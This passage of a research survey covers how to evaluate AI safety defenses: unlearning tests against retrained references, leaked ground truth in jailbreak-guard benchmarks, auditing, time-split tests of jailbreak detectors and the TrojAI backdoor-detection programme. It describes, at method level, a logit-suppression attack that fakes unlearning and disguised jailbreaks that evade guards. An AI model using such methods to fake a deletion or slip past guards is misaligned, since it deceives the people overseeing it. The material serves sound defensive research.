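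A retrained model is a better target for unlearning than total ignorance. A classifier that has never seen a particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat, because it has learned from other photographs. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compared the two targets for forecasting models. One method pushes the predictions for a deleted year towards random noise, but the resulting model does not match one retrained without that year. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to test every claim of unlearning against a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute.

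Retraining a model to use as a reference is usually too expensive for defenders, though researchers who work with small models can do it. They can fairly use the reference to grade a finished model, but using it to choose settings or decide when to stop is oracle selection.

### Choosing settings without the reference

Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, measured how much this advantage is worth when an image classifier must forget a whole class. They compared their own method, UnAct, with Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) and a variant of SSD that needs no labels. Their measure, in percentage points, was:

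distance to retraining = |accuracy on the other classes − the reference's accuracy on them| + accuracy on the forgotten class

A reference model retrained without a class never predicts that class, so a defender knows without retraining that its accuracy there is zero. The defender can look for unlearning settings that also bring accuracy on that class to zero and keep the highest accuracy on the other classes. This rule gave the same settings as using the reference for eight of nine combinations of method and dataset, and settings 0.03 points worse for the ninth. The team applied the rule to the same test images used for the final grading, so the experiment shows that retraining was unnecessary but does not show that the chosen settings would do as well on new images.

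Tuning on the dataset being tested mattered far more. When the team used the settings that had worked best on two other datasets, SSD's distance on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 0.29 to 31.23 points. The variant's distance rose from 0.11 to 93.72, the same as for a model with no unlearning. UnAct's distance stayed at or below 3.46 on every dataset.

When the forget set consists of individual examples, the defender no longer knows the target. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this the "missing targets problem". Unlearning should raise the model's error on each forgotten example to the reference's level and no further. In a test of the unlearning algorithm SCRUB, training for too long made the result worse for many forgotten examples. Researchers with a reference can tell when to stop, but a defender without one cannot. The paper's method estimates the reference's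 outputs and trains the model to match them.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods in language models, advises researchers to tune only with measures that developers would have, which excludes those that need a reference. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) also chooses settings without retraining, using the same rule for every method. This prevents the leak, but it can reward too much forgetting. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, the reference scored 0.31 out of 1 for forgetting, and six of the eight unlearning methods scored higher. Gradient difference ranked first overall with 0.97 but scored 0.003 on a separate measure of similarity to the reference. SimNPO came closest to the reference on both measures, with 0.32 for forgetting and 0.63 for similarity, but ranked sixth.

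### A close match that still remembers

Comparing a model with the reference can also give the wrong answer, as Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found in a controlled experiment:

1. Invent eight facts, four to forget and four to keep.
2. Train a base model on all eight. This produces the "injected" model.
3. Repeat the training without the four facts to be forgotten. This produces the reference.
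4. Apply several unlearning methods to the injected model, each with a range of settings.

Requiring the model to keep four facts makes the task realistic, because otherwise a developer could make it forget perfectly by going back to the base model. Yang and Yeung used nine small open models from five families, with five random seeds each, which gave 45 cases and 820 unlearned candidates.

The usual criterion is how closely a candidate's outputs match the reference's on the wordings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung also tested paraphrases used in neither stage. They measured the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. On the paraphrases, candidates that were adequate by the usual criterion had an average loss 2.82 nats (natural-log units) below the level for facts never learned, so they gave the correct answers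 about 17 times the probability that a model without the knowledge would give. These candidates had learned to suppress particular wordings but retained the facts.

A single reference is also an imprecise standard. For one case in each model family, Yang and Yeung retrained the reference three times and compared the losses on each forgotten fact. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. A candidate within that distance of one reference may be at least as close to it as another retrained reference would be.

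Fixed pass marks did even worse. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to keep. They also set a limit of 0.5 on a "round trip", in which they retaught a candidate the forgotten facts and measured how far it still differed from the injected model. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met both limits and showed no clear sign of remembering, but the reference met all three requirements in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the injected model, which had not been through unlearning, failed the limit on the facts to keep in 41 cases because it had never learned them that well. Yang and Yeung found this error in the pass marks only by grading the reference.

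### A screen that needs no reference

Yang and Yeung's alternative is a screen for remaining knowledge. It uses the base model and 16 comparison facts, which are invented in the same way as the others but never taught to any model. For every forgotten fact and every comparison fact, the screen calculates:

change = candidate's loss on paraphrases of the fact − base model's loss on them

If the candidate has forgotten the facts, the changes in loss should be similar for both groups. If they are significantly lower for the facts it was meant to forget, the candidate retains some information about them, and the screen rejects it. Subtracting the base model's loss accounts for some facts being easier to guess than others. General damage to the model isn't mistaken for forgetting, because it raises the loss on both groups.

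The screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Yang and Yeung then tested the screen on models whose true state they knew, using paraphrases reserved for this test.

| Model | Should it pass? | Passed, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected model | No | 0 |
| Retrained reference | Yes | 44 |
| Router that sends questions about forgotten subjects to the base model and the rest to the injected model | No | 10 |
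| Injected model with the forgotten answers suppressed | No | 28 |

The suppressed model is a simple attack that subtracts 10 from the raw score of each word or word fragment in the forgotten answers. This makes them very unlikely to appear but leaves the knowledge intact. The screen often misses the attack because it tests only for too much knowledge, not too little. Yang and Yeung added a check that the candidate's loss on the forgotten facts was close to the reference's. The attack still passed every check in 12 of the 45 cases, where the penalty happened to bring the loss close to the reference's.

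That extra check uses the reference, so having a reference would not have protected a defender in those 12 cases. Reteaching the facts should expose the attack, because a model that still has them relearns them at once. Yang and Yeung recommend the screen only for models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, and it would not be safe against a supplier trying to fake a deletion.

Passing the screen is weak evidence even without an attack. The median retraining noise across the five model families was 0.93 nats, and only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were demonstrably within that distance of the never-learned level. A stricter version of the screen, with limits based on the reference and its noise, approved 38 candidates in 15 cases and none in the other 30. In those 15 cases, the candidates it chose were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on the paraphrased forgotten facts,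 compared with 5.17 for those chosen by the usual criterion. However, the stricter version selects for this closeness, and 29 of its 38 approvals came from the model family with the noisiest retraining. A defender could not run it because it needs the reference.

A defender can run the basic screen only with the base model, and for facts learned in the original training there is none.

### Why four comparison facts are too few

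Yang and Yeung's original design had four comparison facts for the four forgotten ones, and with that number the screen could not have rejected any candidate. To see why, rank the eight facts by their change in loss. If the candidate knows no more about one group than the other, the forgotten facts are equally likely to occupy any four of the eight positions. The number of possibilities is:

C(8, 4) = 70

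The strongest possible sign of remembering is that the forgotten facts take the four lowest positions. This happens by chance once in 70 times, or 1.4%. That would be low enough for a single test at the usual 5% limit, but in many of the cases there were 20 candidates to test. To keep the risk of any false rejection at 5%, the most extreme result must have a probability of at most 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400. With only 70 orderings, no result is that unlikely, however much the candidate remembers. In general, for m forgotten facts, n comparison facts, K candidates and an error limit α, the screen can reject a candidate only if:

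C(m + n, m) ≥ K ÷ α

With 16 comparison facts there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 orderings, which is more than enough. The number of rejections rose from 0 to 498 on the same candidates. Eight comparison facts, with 495 orderings, would have met the minimum. Extra comparison facts are easy to add because the models only have to be tested on them, whereas extra forgotten facts would change what the injected model learns. Meeting the minimum makes rejection possible, but the screen may still miss small remnants of knowledge.

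### When a defender can do without the reference

Yang and Yeung also prove that a defender without a reference can reliably choose a good candidate only if the available evidence determines how well the reference would do on the forgotten facts. Suppose two situations look identical to the defender, but the reference would do poorly on those facts in one and moderately well in the other. Any selection rule must make the same choice in both, so if no candidate is right for both, the rule fails in at least one.

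The condition holds for facts that nobody could guess. A reference model should do no better on them than on any other fact it has never learned, so comparison facts show the right level. The condition fails when the retained data contain clues. If a model must forget that a woman lives in France but may remember that she lives in Lyon, it can still infer her country after retraining, so a defender who demanded complete ignorance would reject even a perfect result.

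This happened with TOFU. The reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, but the loss on new comparison questions was about 8. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. Yang and Yeung explain that a model can infer TOFU's answers from their style, which it learns from the authors it keeps. The comparison questions may have been part of the problem, since the answers to new questions in exactly the same style should be about as easy to guess. Better-matched questions might narrow the gap, but without the reference a defender could not tell whether they matched well enough.

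A defender can estimate whether the condition holds. Yang and Yeung gave the base model the relevant clues in its prompt, measured its loss on the forgotten facts, and subtracted the injected model's loss. A small difference suggests that a retrained model could infer the facts from the same clues. In a controlled test, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the injected model, but it did not help predict how good the chosen candidate would be.

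Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the theorem depends on strong assumptions, and it covers only selection based on this kind of evidence. A defender who can inspect the model's internal activity or who knows how it was trained may have other options. For example, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes using statistical dependence to detect the influence of forgotten data without a retrained model.

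### Matching the outputs but keeping the knowledge

A model can match the retrained reference's accuracy without any real unlearning. Muizz and colleagues showed this with a mask that stops a classifier from predicting the forgotten class and changes nothing else. The masked model was 0.09 to 0.33 points from the retrained model on the three datasets, and closer than UnAct on two of them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared the internal activity of unlearned models with that of a group of retrained models. Even when the unlearned models' outputs suggested success, the models often still differed internally from the retrained ones.

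Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested unlearning with the best possible information, the reference model's outputs. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a reference on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs on both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates to find the fastest relearning, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the reference learned it. The result was the same when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

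The difference came from the starting parameters. A new model with random parameters, trained to copy the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the reference. It had never contained the unwanted knowledge, and copying the reference's outputs did not add it. The bilingual model had apparently kept much of its Korean in its parameters, even though its outputs no longer showed it. This matters most when outsiders can fine-tune the model, as they can with open-weight models.

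Lee and colleagues turned this into a method that needs no reference. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model to copy the result. This takes a lot of computing power, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the scale of the noise. More damage made relearning slower but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as full retraining did and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that had to forget hazardous knowledge. The method still slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%,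 and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the copy on too little data.

### Deletions that a test can miss

A test can also make the opposite error and miss a deletion that took place. To investigate this, Luo and colleagues trained 502 image classifiers, retraining without one chosen image at a time so that they knew the deletion was exact. They tried to detect each deletion from the models' responses. For 7.8% of the chosen images, the test succeeded only when it included internal activity that the final classification step does not use. The deletion of one photograph of a cocker spaniel was missed with 36 measurements of internal activity but detected with 256. Adding more measurements pushed the false-alarm rate above the 5% limit.

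A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. The training data contained each of the 256 pairings of 16 colours and 16 shapes once, and the model learned to generate such pairs. Luo and colleagues retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out one pair each time, and drew 1,020 outputs per test. They counted a deletion as detectable if the test detected it at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time when any other pair was deleted.

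The test could detect none of the 256 deletions when it counted colours and shapes separately, but it could detect all 256 when it counted pairs in the same outputs. Deleting the red circle, for instance, lowers the expected number of red outputs only from 64 to 60, which is well within random variation, and deleting the red triangle has the same effect. In the pair counts, the deleted red circle should almost never appear, while each remaining pair should appear about four times.

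Luo and colleagues also derive a general limit. Suppose a test has to recognise n different deletions by weighted sums of r independent measurements. Relative to its response to the right deletion, its strongest response to a wrong one must be at least:

√((n − r) ÷ (r × (n − 1)))

The separate colour and shape counts amount to 30 independent measurements, so the minimum for 256 deletions is 17%. In the experiment, the strongest wrong response averaged 77.5% with separate counts and 0.4% with pair counts.

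A test can also mistake a partial deletion for a complete one. In a version with 16 pairs, Luo and colleagues asked, for each of the 120 possible requests to delete two pairs, whether a weighted sum could respond at most a quarter as strongly to other deletions as to the requested one. This was possible for all 120 requests when the other deletions shared no pair with the request, but for none once they included deletions of just one of the two requested pairs. Researchers who check a test only against unrelated deletions could therefore miss this fault.

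Most of the tests in these experiments took their alarm thresholds from retrained models, which a defender would not have. One exception was a fixed rule for the colours and shapes, which reports a deletion if a pair never appears in the outputs. With 1,020 outputs, it detected all 256 deletions and gave a false alarm for a retained pair about 1.8% of the time. The rule works because the model has so few possible outputs, and a language model has far too many to count this way.

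## Finding leaked information and measuring its worth

An auditor can check a single method for oracle side information by listing everything it uses, tracing each item through the code, and running the method with and without the suspicious items. The list and the trace show whether the test gave the method information a defender would lack, and the runs show how much that information raised the score.

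Finding leaked information can require checking a paper's code and data as well as reading its text. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers with published code and data that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Four contained leaks, none of which could have been found from the text alone. These were the same four papers that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

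### Listing what the method uses

The list should cover design, training, the choice of settings, run time and scoring. For each item, the auditor notes who would supply it in real use, when, at what cost and with what errors.

A hypothetical guard decodes disguised requests before judging them. It has a separate decoder for each kind of disguise, such as a cipher or a programming exercise, so choosing the right one requires knowing which disguise a prompt uses.

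| Item | Stage | Supplier in real use | When | Cost | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of disguise to handle | Design | Developers, from published attacks | Before release | Staff time | Omits new disguises |
| 500 example attacks | Training | Public collections | Before release | Low | Some are out of date |
| Alarm threshold | Settings | Developers, from harmless prompts | Before release | Low | Wrong if traffic changes |
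| The prompt | Run time | User | With each request | None | None |
| Name of the disguise | Run time | A classifier | Before decoding | One extra model call | Wrong for some prompts |
| Plain request behind the attack | Scoring | Nobody | Never | – | – |

Information that nobody could supply is acceptable if the testers use it only to grade a finished verdict, as they do with the plain request here. The name of the disguise needs closer checking because the test's labels could supply it without errors.

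Information that is accurate and easy to get can still become available too late to use. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. A doctor would not have that information for a new patient.

Design assumptions are the hardest items to list because they may not appear in the code as variables. Pratap and colleagues looked for them by predicting what would happen if an assumption were false. For example, the defense Erase-and-Check deletes up to a set number of words or word fragments from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. It assumes the attack is at the end. If that is false, changing the maximum number of deletions should have no effect. For jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, the attack success rate stayed exactly the same when the maximum changed.

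### Tracing each variable to its source

The auditor starts at the line of code that runs the defense and traces each input back to where it entered the program. Each input is the attacker's text, something the defender made, or ground truth (the correct answers held by the testers). When Zhang and colleagues audited other teams' code, they checked how many text fields each record contained and which ones the defense's internal step read. If the program uses a single field for both the attack and the request behind it, the auditor can't tell from the code alone which one the defense received, and must look at the data.

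A quick first check uses the one-line script that Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish, which runs the whole defense on any given input. They wanted to make defenses easier for others to test, but an auditor can also use the script to find leaked information by typing in a prompt by hand. If the script needs anything else, such as a category, that item belongs on the list. Running a method on a small amount of live traffic, which Kapoor and Narayanan mention as common advice for engineers, works similarly because live traffic has no ground-truth fields. Neither check would expose a threshold that someone had already tuned on the test attacks.

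The auditor has to continue the trace through saved files. In two of the four civil-war papers, the leak came from a reused dataset whose missing values were already filled in. A safety method may likewise load a saved steering vector, threshold or cleaned list of prompts, and the auditor then needs the script that produced the file.

Kapoor and Narayanan's classification of leaks can help the auditor decide what to look for. Four of its eight types involve contact between training and test data:

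- having no separate test set
- preparing both sets of data together
- choosing the model's input variables using both sets
- having duplicates across the two sets

In three more types, the test data do not match the claim because they come from the wrong period, are related to the training examples, or are a biased sample. In the remaining type, which is the closest to a leak at run time, the model uses information it could not legitimately have. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this type because judging what is legitimate requires knowledge of the field.

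A field can contain the answer even when its name doesn't suggest it. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested AI agents that look up figures in the datasheets of electronic components. A late code review found that their program copied the whole record for each question into the agent's prompt, including the correct answer and how leniently they would grade the agent's response. A less obvious leak came from the record's description field, which was meant to clarify the question but in most cases included the answer. One question also stated an operating condition that was the same number as the answer. An auditor who only searched the code for a variable called "answer" would have missed these leaks, so it is important to read a sample of the text that the method receives.

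### Running the method four ways

Information can reach a method without affecting its score. Ye and Lin's agents originally had tools that could measure some of the quantities in the datasheets. In every run, GPT-5.1 used these tools before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80% of runs. When Ye and Lin withheld the tools until the agent had answered, both models still got all 25 questions right.

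To find out what an item is worth, the auditor runs the method on the same attacks with four versions of it:

- **True:** the test's ground truth.
- **Estimated:** the best information that a defender could obtain. This should come from a working procedure, such as a classifier. Adding random errors to the true information is a poor substitute, because a real classifier may make most of its errors on the hardest attacks.
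- **Withheld:** no information, or a neutral default.
- **Wrong:** plausible but incorrect information. One way to produce it is to swap the true information between attacks that differ, which keeps the format and the frequencies the same.

A run with no defense at all is also useful, because the model may refuse many of the attacks by itself.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
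| True and estimated are both well above withheld | A defender can get most of the benefit | Use the estimated score as the main result |
| True is well above withheld, but estimated is not | The benefit exists mainly in the test | Find a better estimate or remove the item |
| Estimated is below withheld | Wrong estimates do more harm than right ones do good | Remove the item, or use it only when the estimate is confident |
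| Wrong is about as good as true, and both are above withheld | The method needs something in that position, but the content doesn't matter | Look for another explanation, such as stricter refusals |
| All four are about equal | The method ignores the item, or the test failed to change it | Compare the responses as well as the scores |

Zhang and colleagues found that ECSO lowered attack success even when the picture had nothing to do with the request. In a test that gave ECSO the plain requests, attack success fell from 60% to 25% with an unrelated picture and from 56% to 16% with a blank one.

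As with the spam filter, the benign refusal rate must be the same in all four runs. The auditor can set each version's threshold on a separate collection of harmless prompts so that each version refuses, say, 2% of them. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a ROC curve, which shows the comparison at every threshold. If a method has no adjustable threshold, the auditor should report the benign refusal rate next to the share of attacks blocked.

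Harmless prompts should also come with the same kinds of information as the attacks. If only attacks came with the name of a disguise, the hypothetical guard could get a perfect score by refusing every prompt with a name attached. The test should therefore include harmless prompts in the formats that attacks use as disguises, such as genuine programming exercises, and some attacks with no disguise.

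Some methods cannot run with an item missing, but a neutral default may be able to replace it, such as trying every decoder or giving all categories equal weight. The choice of default can affect the result, since an empty text field might confuse a language model, so it is worth trying more than one. If no default makes sense, researchers should compare the method with whatever the defender would do instead, which may be a simpler method or nothing. For unlearning without a forget set, for example, they would compare it with the original model. If there is no way to estimate the information either, researchers can claim only that the method works for defenders who already have it. They should then compare it with other methods that receive the same information, as the tests of NEEDLE did by including fine-tuning with the trigger.

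The four runs should take place close together in time. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 conditions on different days with the same settings, and the attack success rate changed by a median of 2 points and by as much as 10.

### A worked example with 200 attacks

Suppose an auditor tests the hypothetical guard on 200 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. Every version refuses 10 of the harmless prompts, or 2%.

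| Name of the disguise | Attacks blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 180 | 90% |
| Estimated by a classifier | 150 | 75% |
| Withheld | 120 | 60% |
| Wrong | 90 | 45% |

True names add 30 points over having no names, and the classifier's names add 15. The oracle gap is therefore 15 points, and a defender who has only the classifier's names gets half the benefit of true names.

The run with wrong names can be used to calculate how accurate the classifier has to be, as with a router that picks steering vectors. The guard blocks 90% of attacks when the name is right, 45% when it is wrong, and 60% with no names, so the classifier helps only if it is right more than one third of the time. Being right two thirds of the time would give the 75% in the table. If the auditor tested the classifier separately and found it right 80% of the time, the predicted block rate would be 81%. The table's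 figure is 6 points lower, which would suggest that the classifier fails on the attacks where the correct name helps the guard most, or that its mistakes are more harmful than random ones.

The difference of 30 attacks between the run with the true names and the run with the estimated names could be partly luck. Both runs used the same attacks, so the auditor can compare the results attack by attack.

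| | Blocked with estimated name | Not blocked with estimated name |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked with true name** | 144 | 36 |
| **Not blocked with true name** | 6 | 14 |

McNemar's test uses only the 42 attacks that had different outcomes in the two runs. The other 158 give no evidence about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 42 would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would favour each version. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

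(36 − 6)² ÷ (36 + 6) = 900 ÷ 42 ≈ 21.4

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 21.4 or more about four times in a million.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The formula above exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The "exact" version was too cautious, with an average rate of 2%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which never exceeded 5%. The choice can matter in small samples. In a medical study where seven children changed in one direction and one in the other, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance was 3.4% with the simple formula and 7.0% with the exact test. With a split of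 36 to 6, every version gives the same conclusion.

The totals alone are not enough to calculate the result. Totals of 180 and 150 could come from a split of 30 to 0, which gives 30.0, or 50 to 20, which gives 12.9. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts in the paired table. The counts also show how precisely the test measured the gap:

standard error = √(42 − 30² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

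The 95% confidence interval for the gap is therefore about 9 to 21 points.

The auditor can conclude that the guard does better with true names than with this classifier's names, on attacks like these and at this benign refusal rate. The gap might be different with other attacks, and a better classifier could reduce it. Telling buyers that the guard blocks 90% of attacks would be misleading.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 200 attacks are 20 requests, each disguised in ten ways, the split of 36 to 6 may reflect only a few unusual requests, and the analysis should group the attacks by request. The test also does not account for models that behave differently from day to day, so the auditor should repeat the whole comparison.

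There may still be a gap even if the difference is not significant. With the deployable read, ECSO's 3-point reduction in attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a 95% interval from a 13-point fall to a 7-point rise. An auditor who tests many items will also find some differences by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in 54 comparisons, and 24 remained significant.

### What existing checklists leave out

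Security templates mostly describe the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for defenses against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The template specifies how many queries and different prompts the attacker has, and which features of the interface are available. The paper shows that such details can change the verdict on a defense. One defense alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training, but an attacker who deleted repetitive passages trained a significantly better model.

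That defense uses a substitute for the attacker's model to estimate which words would harm its training. The similarity between the two models is side information, and the template has no entry for it. The test was fair in this respect because the substitute was a Qwen model and the attacker's was a Llama model.

Standards for documenting AI models have similar omissions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires threat descriptions to include the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities of concern. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes that model cards, the short documents that describe a model, include a security section covering attack risks, the protections developers have applied and the results of security tests. None of these entries would record what information a protection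 received when its developers tested it.

The model info sheet, which Kapoor and Narayanan propose, comes closer. Researchers must argue in it that they kept training and test data separate, that every input variable is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases their claim is about. The argument about input variables could cover the name of a disguise, but that name is legitimate if a classifier produced it and not if it came from the test's labels, so a safety version of the sheet would need to record each item's source, the resources needed to obtain it, and its errors. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a false entry could reassure reviewers.

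Medicine has a more detailed tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), designed for models that predict health outcomes. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers also rate whether the model's input variables suit its intended use, which is close to asking what a defender could obtain. However, the tool defines data leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, which would not cover a test that supplies the correct label at run time.

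### Reporting the results and protecting the test

A paper should include the information list, present the score obtained with estimated information as its main result, and state that a defender could not obtain the score that uses true information. For the hypothetical guard, the summary could be "The guard blocked 75% of attacks when a classifier named the disguise, 90% when given the true name and 60% when given no name. It refused 2% of harmless prompts in each case." The paper should also give the classifier's accuracy and cost, the result with no defense, the paired counts, and how the authors chose the settings.

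Zhang and colleagues found that two runs with identical defense settings could still be different experiments. For instance, one might include an extra system message that the program stored outside those settings. When they mistakenly grouped such runs, attack success appeared to change by 43 to 51 points between days. Researchers should therefore save the exact text that each internal step received.

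Test code can also make leaks less likely:

1. Store the attacker's text separately from the ground truth.
2. Build the defense's input from a list of permitted fields, so that any field someone adds later stays hidden by default.
3. Use the same function to build the input for every method in the comparison.
4. Put a unique marker in every ground-truth field, and stop the run if a marker reaches the defense.
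5. Save the defense's verdict before the grading program opens the ground truth.

For the run with true information, the program can release one named field and record that it did so.

Ye and Lin fixed their leaks with a list of permitted fields and a single function, and added 12 automated tests to stop later changes from reintroducing them. They also had to rewrite the descriptions by hand. Markers detect copied text but not paraphrases, so they would not have caught these descriptions. They would also miss a threshold calculated from the labels.

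### Decisions that a new run cannot undo

Withholding an item from a method does not erase what its designers have already learned. If they chose the guard's decoders and prompt wording by watching how it did on the test attacks, those choices remain when the auditor removes the names. The score of 60% without the names could therefore still be too high. It could also underestimate what is possible without them, because designers who had never had the names might have built a better guard.

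Ye and Lin faced this problem after fixing their leaks, and wrote, "Re-running the numbers does not re-make the decisions." They used their project's history to date each decision. The rules for matching answers and the minimum confidence levels came before the fix, so results from leaky runs might have influenced them. The rules for detecting agents that had not properly consulted the datasheet came four days after the fix.

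They then asked someone who had not seen the existing matching rules or any of the runs to write their own from the datasheets. Apart from differences in notation, the numbers agreed for 21 of the 23 questions this person answered. An attempt to do the same for the confidence levels failed because the instructions were ambiguous.

A team with a jailbreak defense could similarly ask a colleague who has not seen the test attacks to choose the layer and threshold. This would not work for the defense's central idea, which the team would have to test on attacks its designers have not seen.

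## Testing on attacks the designers have not seen

Designers cannot forget the attacks they have studied, so they have to finalize a method and then test it on attacks they have never seen. There are three main ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Who holds the secret | What the designers receive | When they must stop changing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by time | Nobody, if the attacks do not exist yet | Attacks up to a chosen date | On that date |
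| Competition | The organisers | Models or data to practise on, and some facts about the attack | At each submission, and finally at the deadline |
| Blind audit | The team that planted the flaw, and a referee | The model, but not the flaw | When they submit their verdict |

Testers still need to compare how a defense performs with true, estimated, withheld and wrong information, because a program can give a guardrail the plain request behind a new attack as easily as the one behind an old attack.

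### Splitting by time

Time-ordered tests have a longer history in malware detection than in AI safety. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and set three rules for a fair test. Only the first rule had appeared in earlier work.

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period.
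3. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimated at 10%.

They then tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with and without the first two rules. The table shows each classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random across the three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
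| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, whereas a classifier in real use has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. If the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a classifier can also succeed by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by the programming functions they use. Fomin's detectors could similarly have recognised the dataset instead of the attack.

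Breaking the third rule can also inflate a score. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. It had the highest published score of the three classifiers the team compared, but ranked last when tested under all three rules. A deep-learning classifier ranked first in that test, with a score of 0.64.

These realistic scores are averages over 24 monthly results:

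area under time = 1 ÷ (N − 1) × sum of (F1 in month k + F1 in month k + 1) ÷ 2

Here N is the number of months, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. A classifier that declines steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets 0.6, the same as one that stays at 0.6 throughout, so the monthly curve also matters. DREBIN beat the deep-learning classifier for the first few months, which would make it the better choice for a defender who retrains often. However, *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that retraining may not be enough to keep performance steady.

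In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining the detector every week only on its own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as having people label every prompt. But the method depends on jailbreaks changing slowly, because a detector that fails to recognise a new technique will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. For such cases the team built a separate monitor, which replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks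 overall but caught some unfamiliar ones that the retrained detector missed.

The decline to 5.5% may understate the problem. Many of the test jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on them, and the team drew a daily sample in proportion to the votes, so a popular jailbreak could appear month after month. The test also excludes automated attacks and attackers who know about the detector.

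Attacks recorded after the training period can still use techniques that appeared during it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) trained network intrusion detectors on the earliest 70% of the traffic in each attack family and tested them on the latest 30%. One detector's success rate was 99.8% on this split, compared with 100% on a random split, but it averaged 40% when a whole family was missing from the training data. Reports of time-ordered tests should therefore state how many of the attacks use a technique absent from the training period, and give a separate score for those.

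Splitting an old dataset by date also keeps later attacks out of the training data, but the designers still know about them. Anyone who builds a jailbreak detector in 2025 and tests it on prompts from 2023 already knows which techniques became popular in 2023. A stricter test would freeze the detector, wait, and score it on attacks that appear afterwards. This is slow, partly because reliable labels take time. Antivirus verdicts on a new app need about a year to settle, which is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues used no apps from after 2016.

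### Competitions with hidden backdoors

Organisers who plant their own backdoors do not have to wait for new attacks. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a US programme that began in 2020 under the intelligence research agency IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how a typical round worked:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors.
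2. It released some as practice models and kept the rest in a test set and a holdout set.
3. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, and NIST ran these on the test models with no network connection.
4. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and teams could submit again about every 12 hours.
5. NIST ran detectors on the holdout models to check whether the teams had tailored them to the test set.

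NIST accepted only programs because teams with access to the test models could have inspected them manually. Over the whole programme, NIST produced 19,264 models for these sets.

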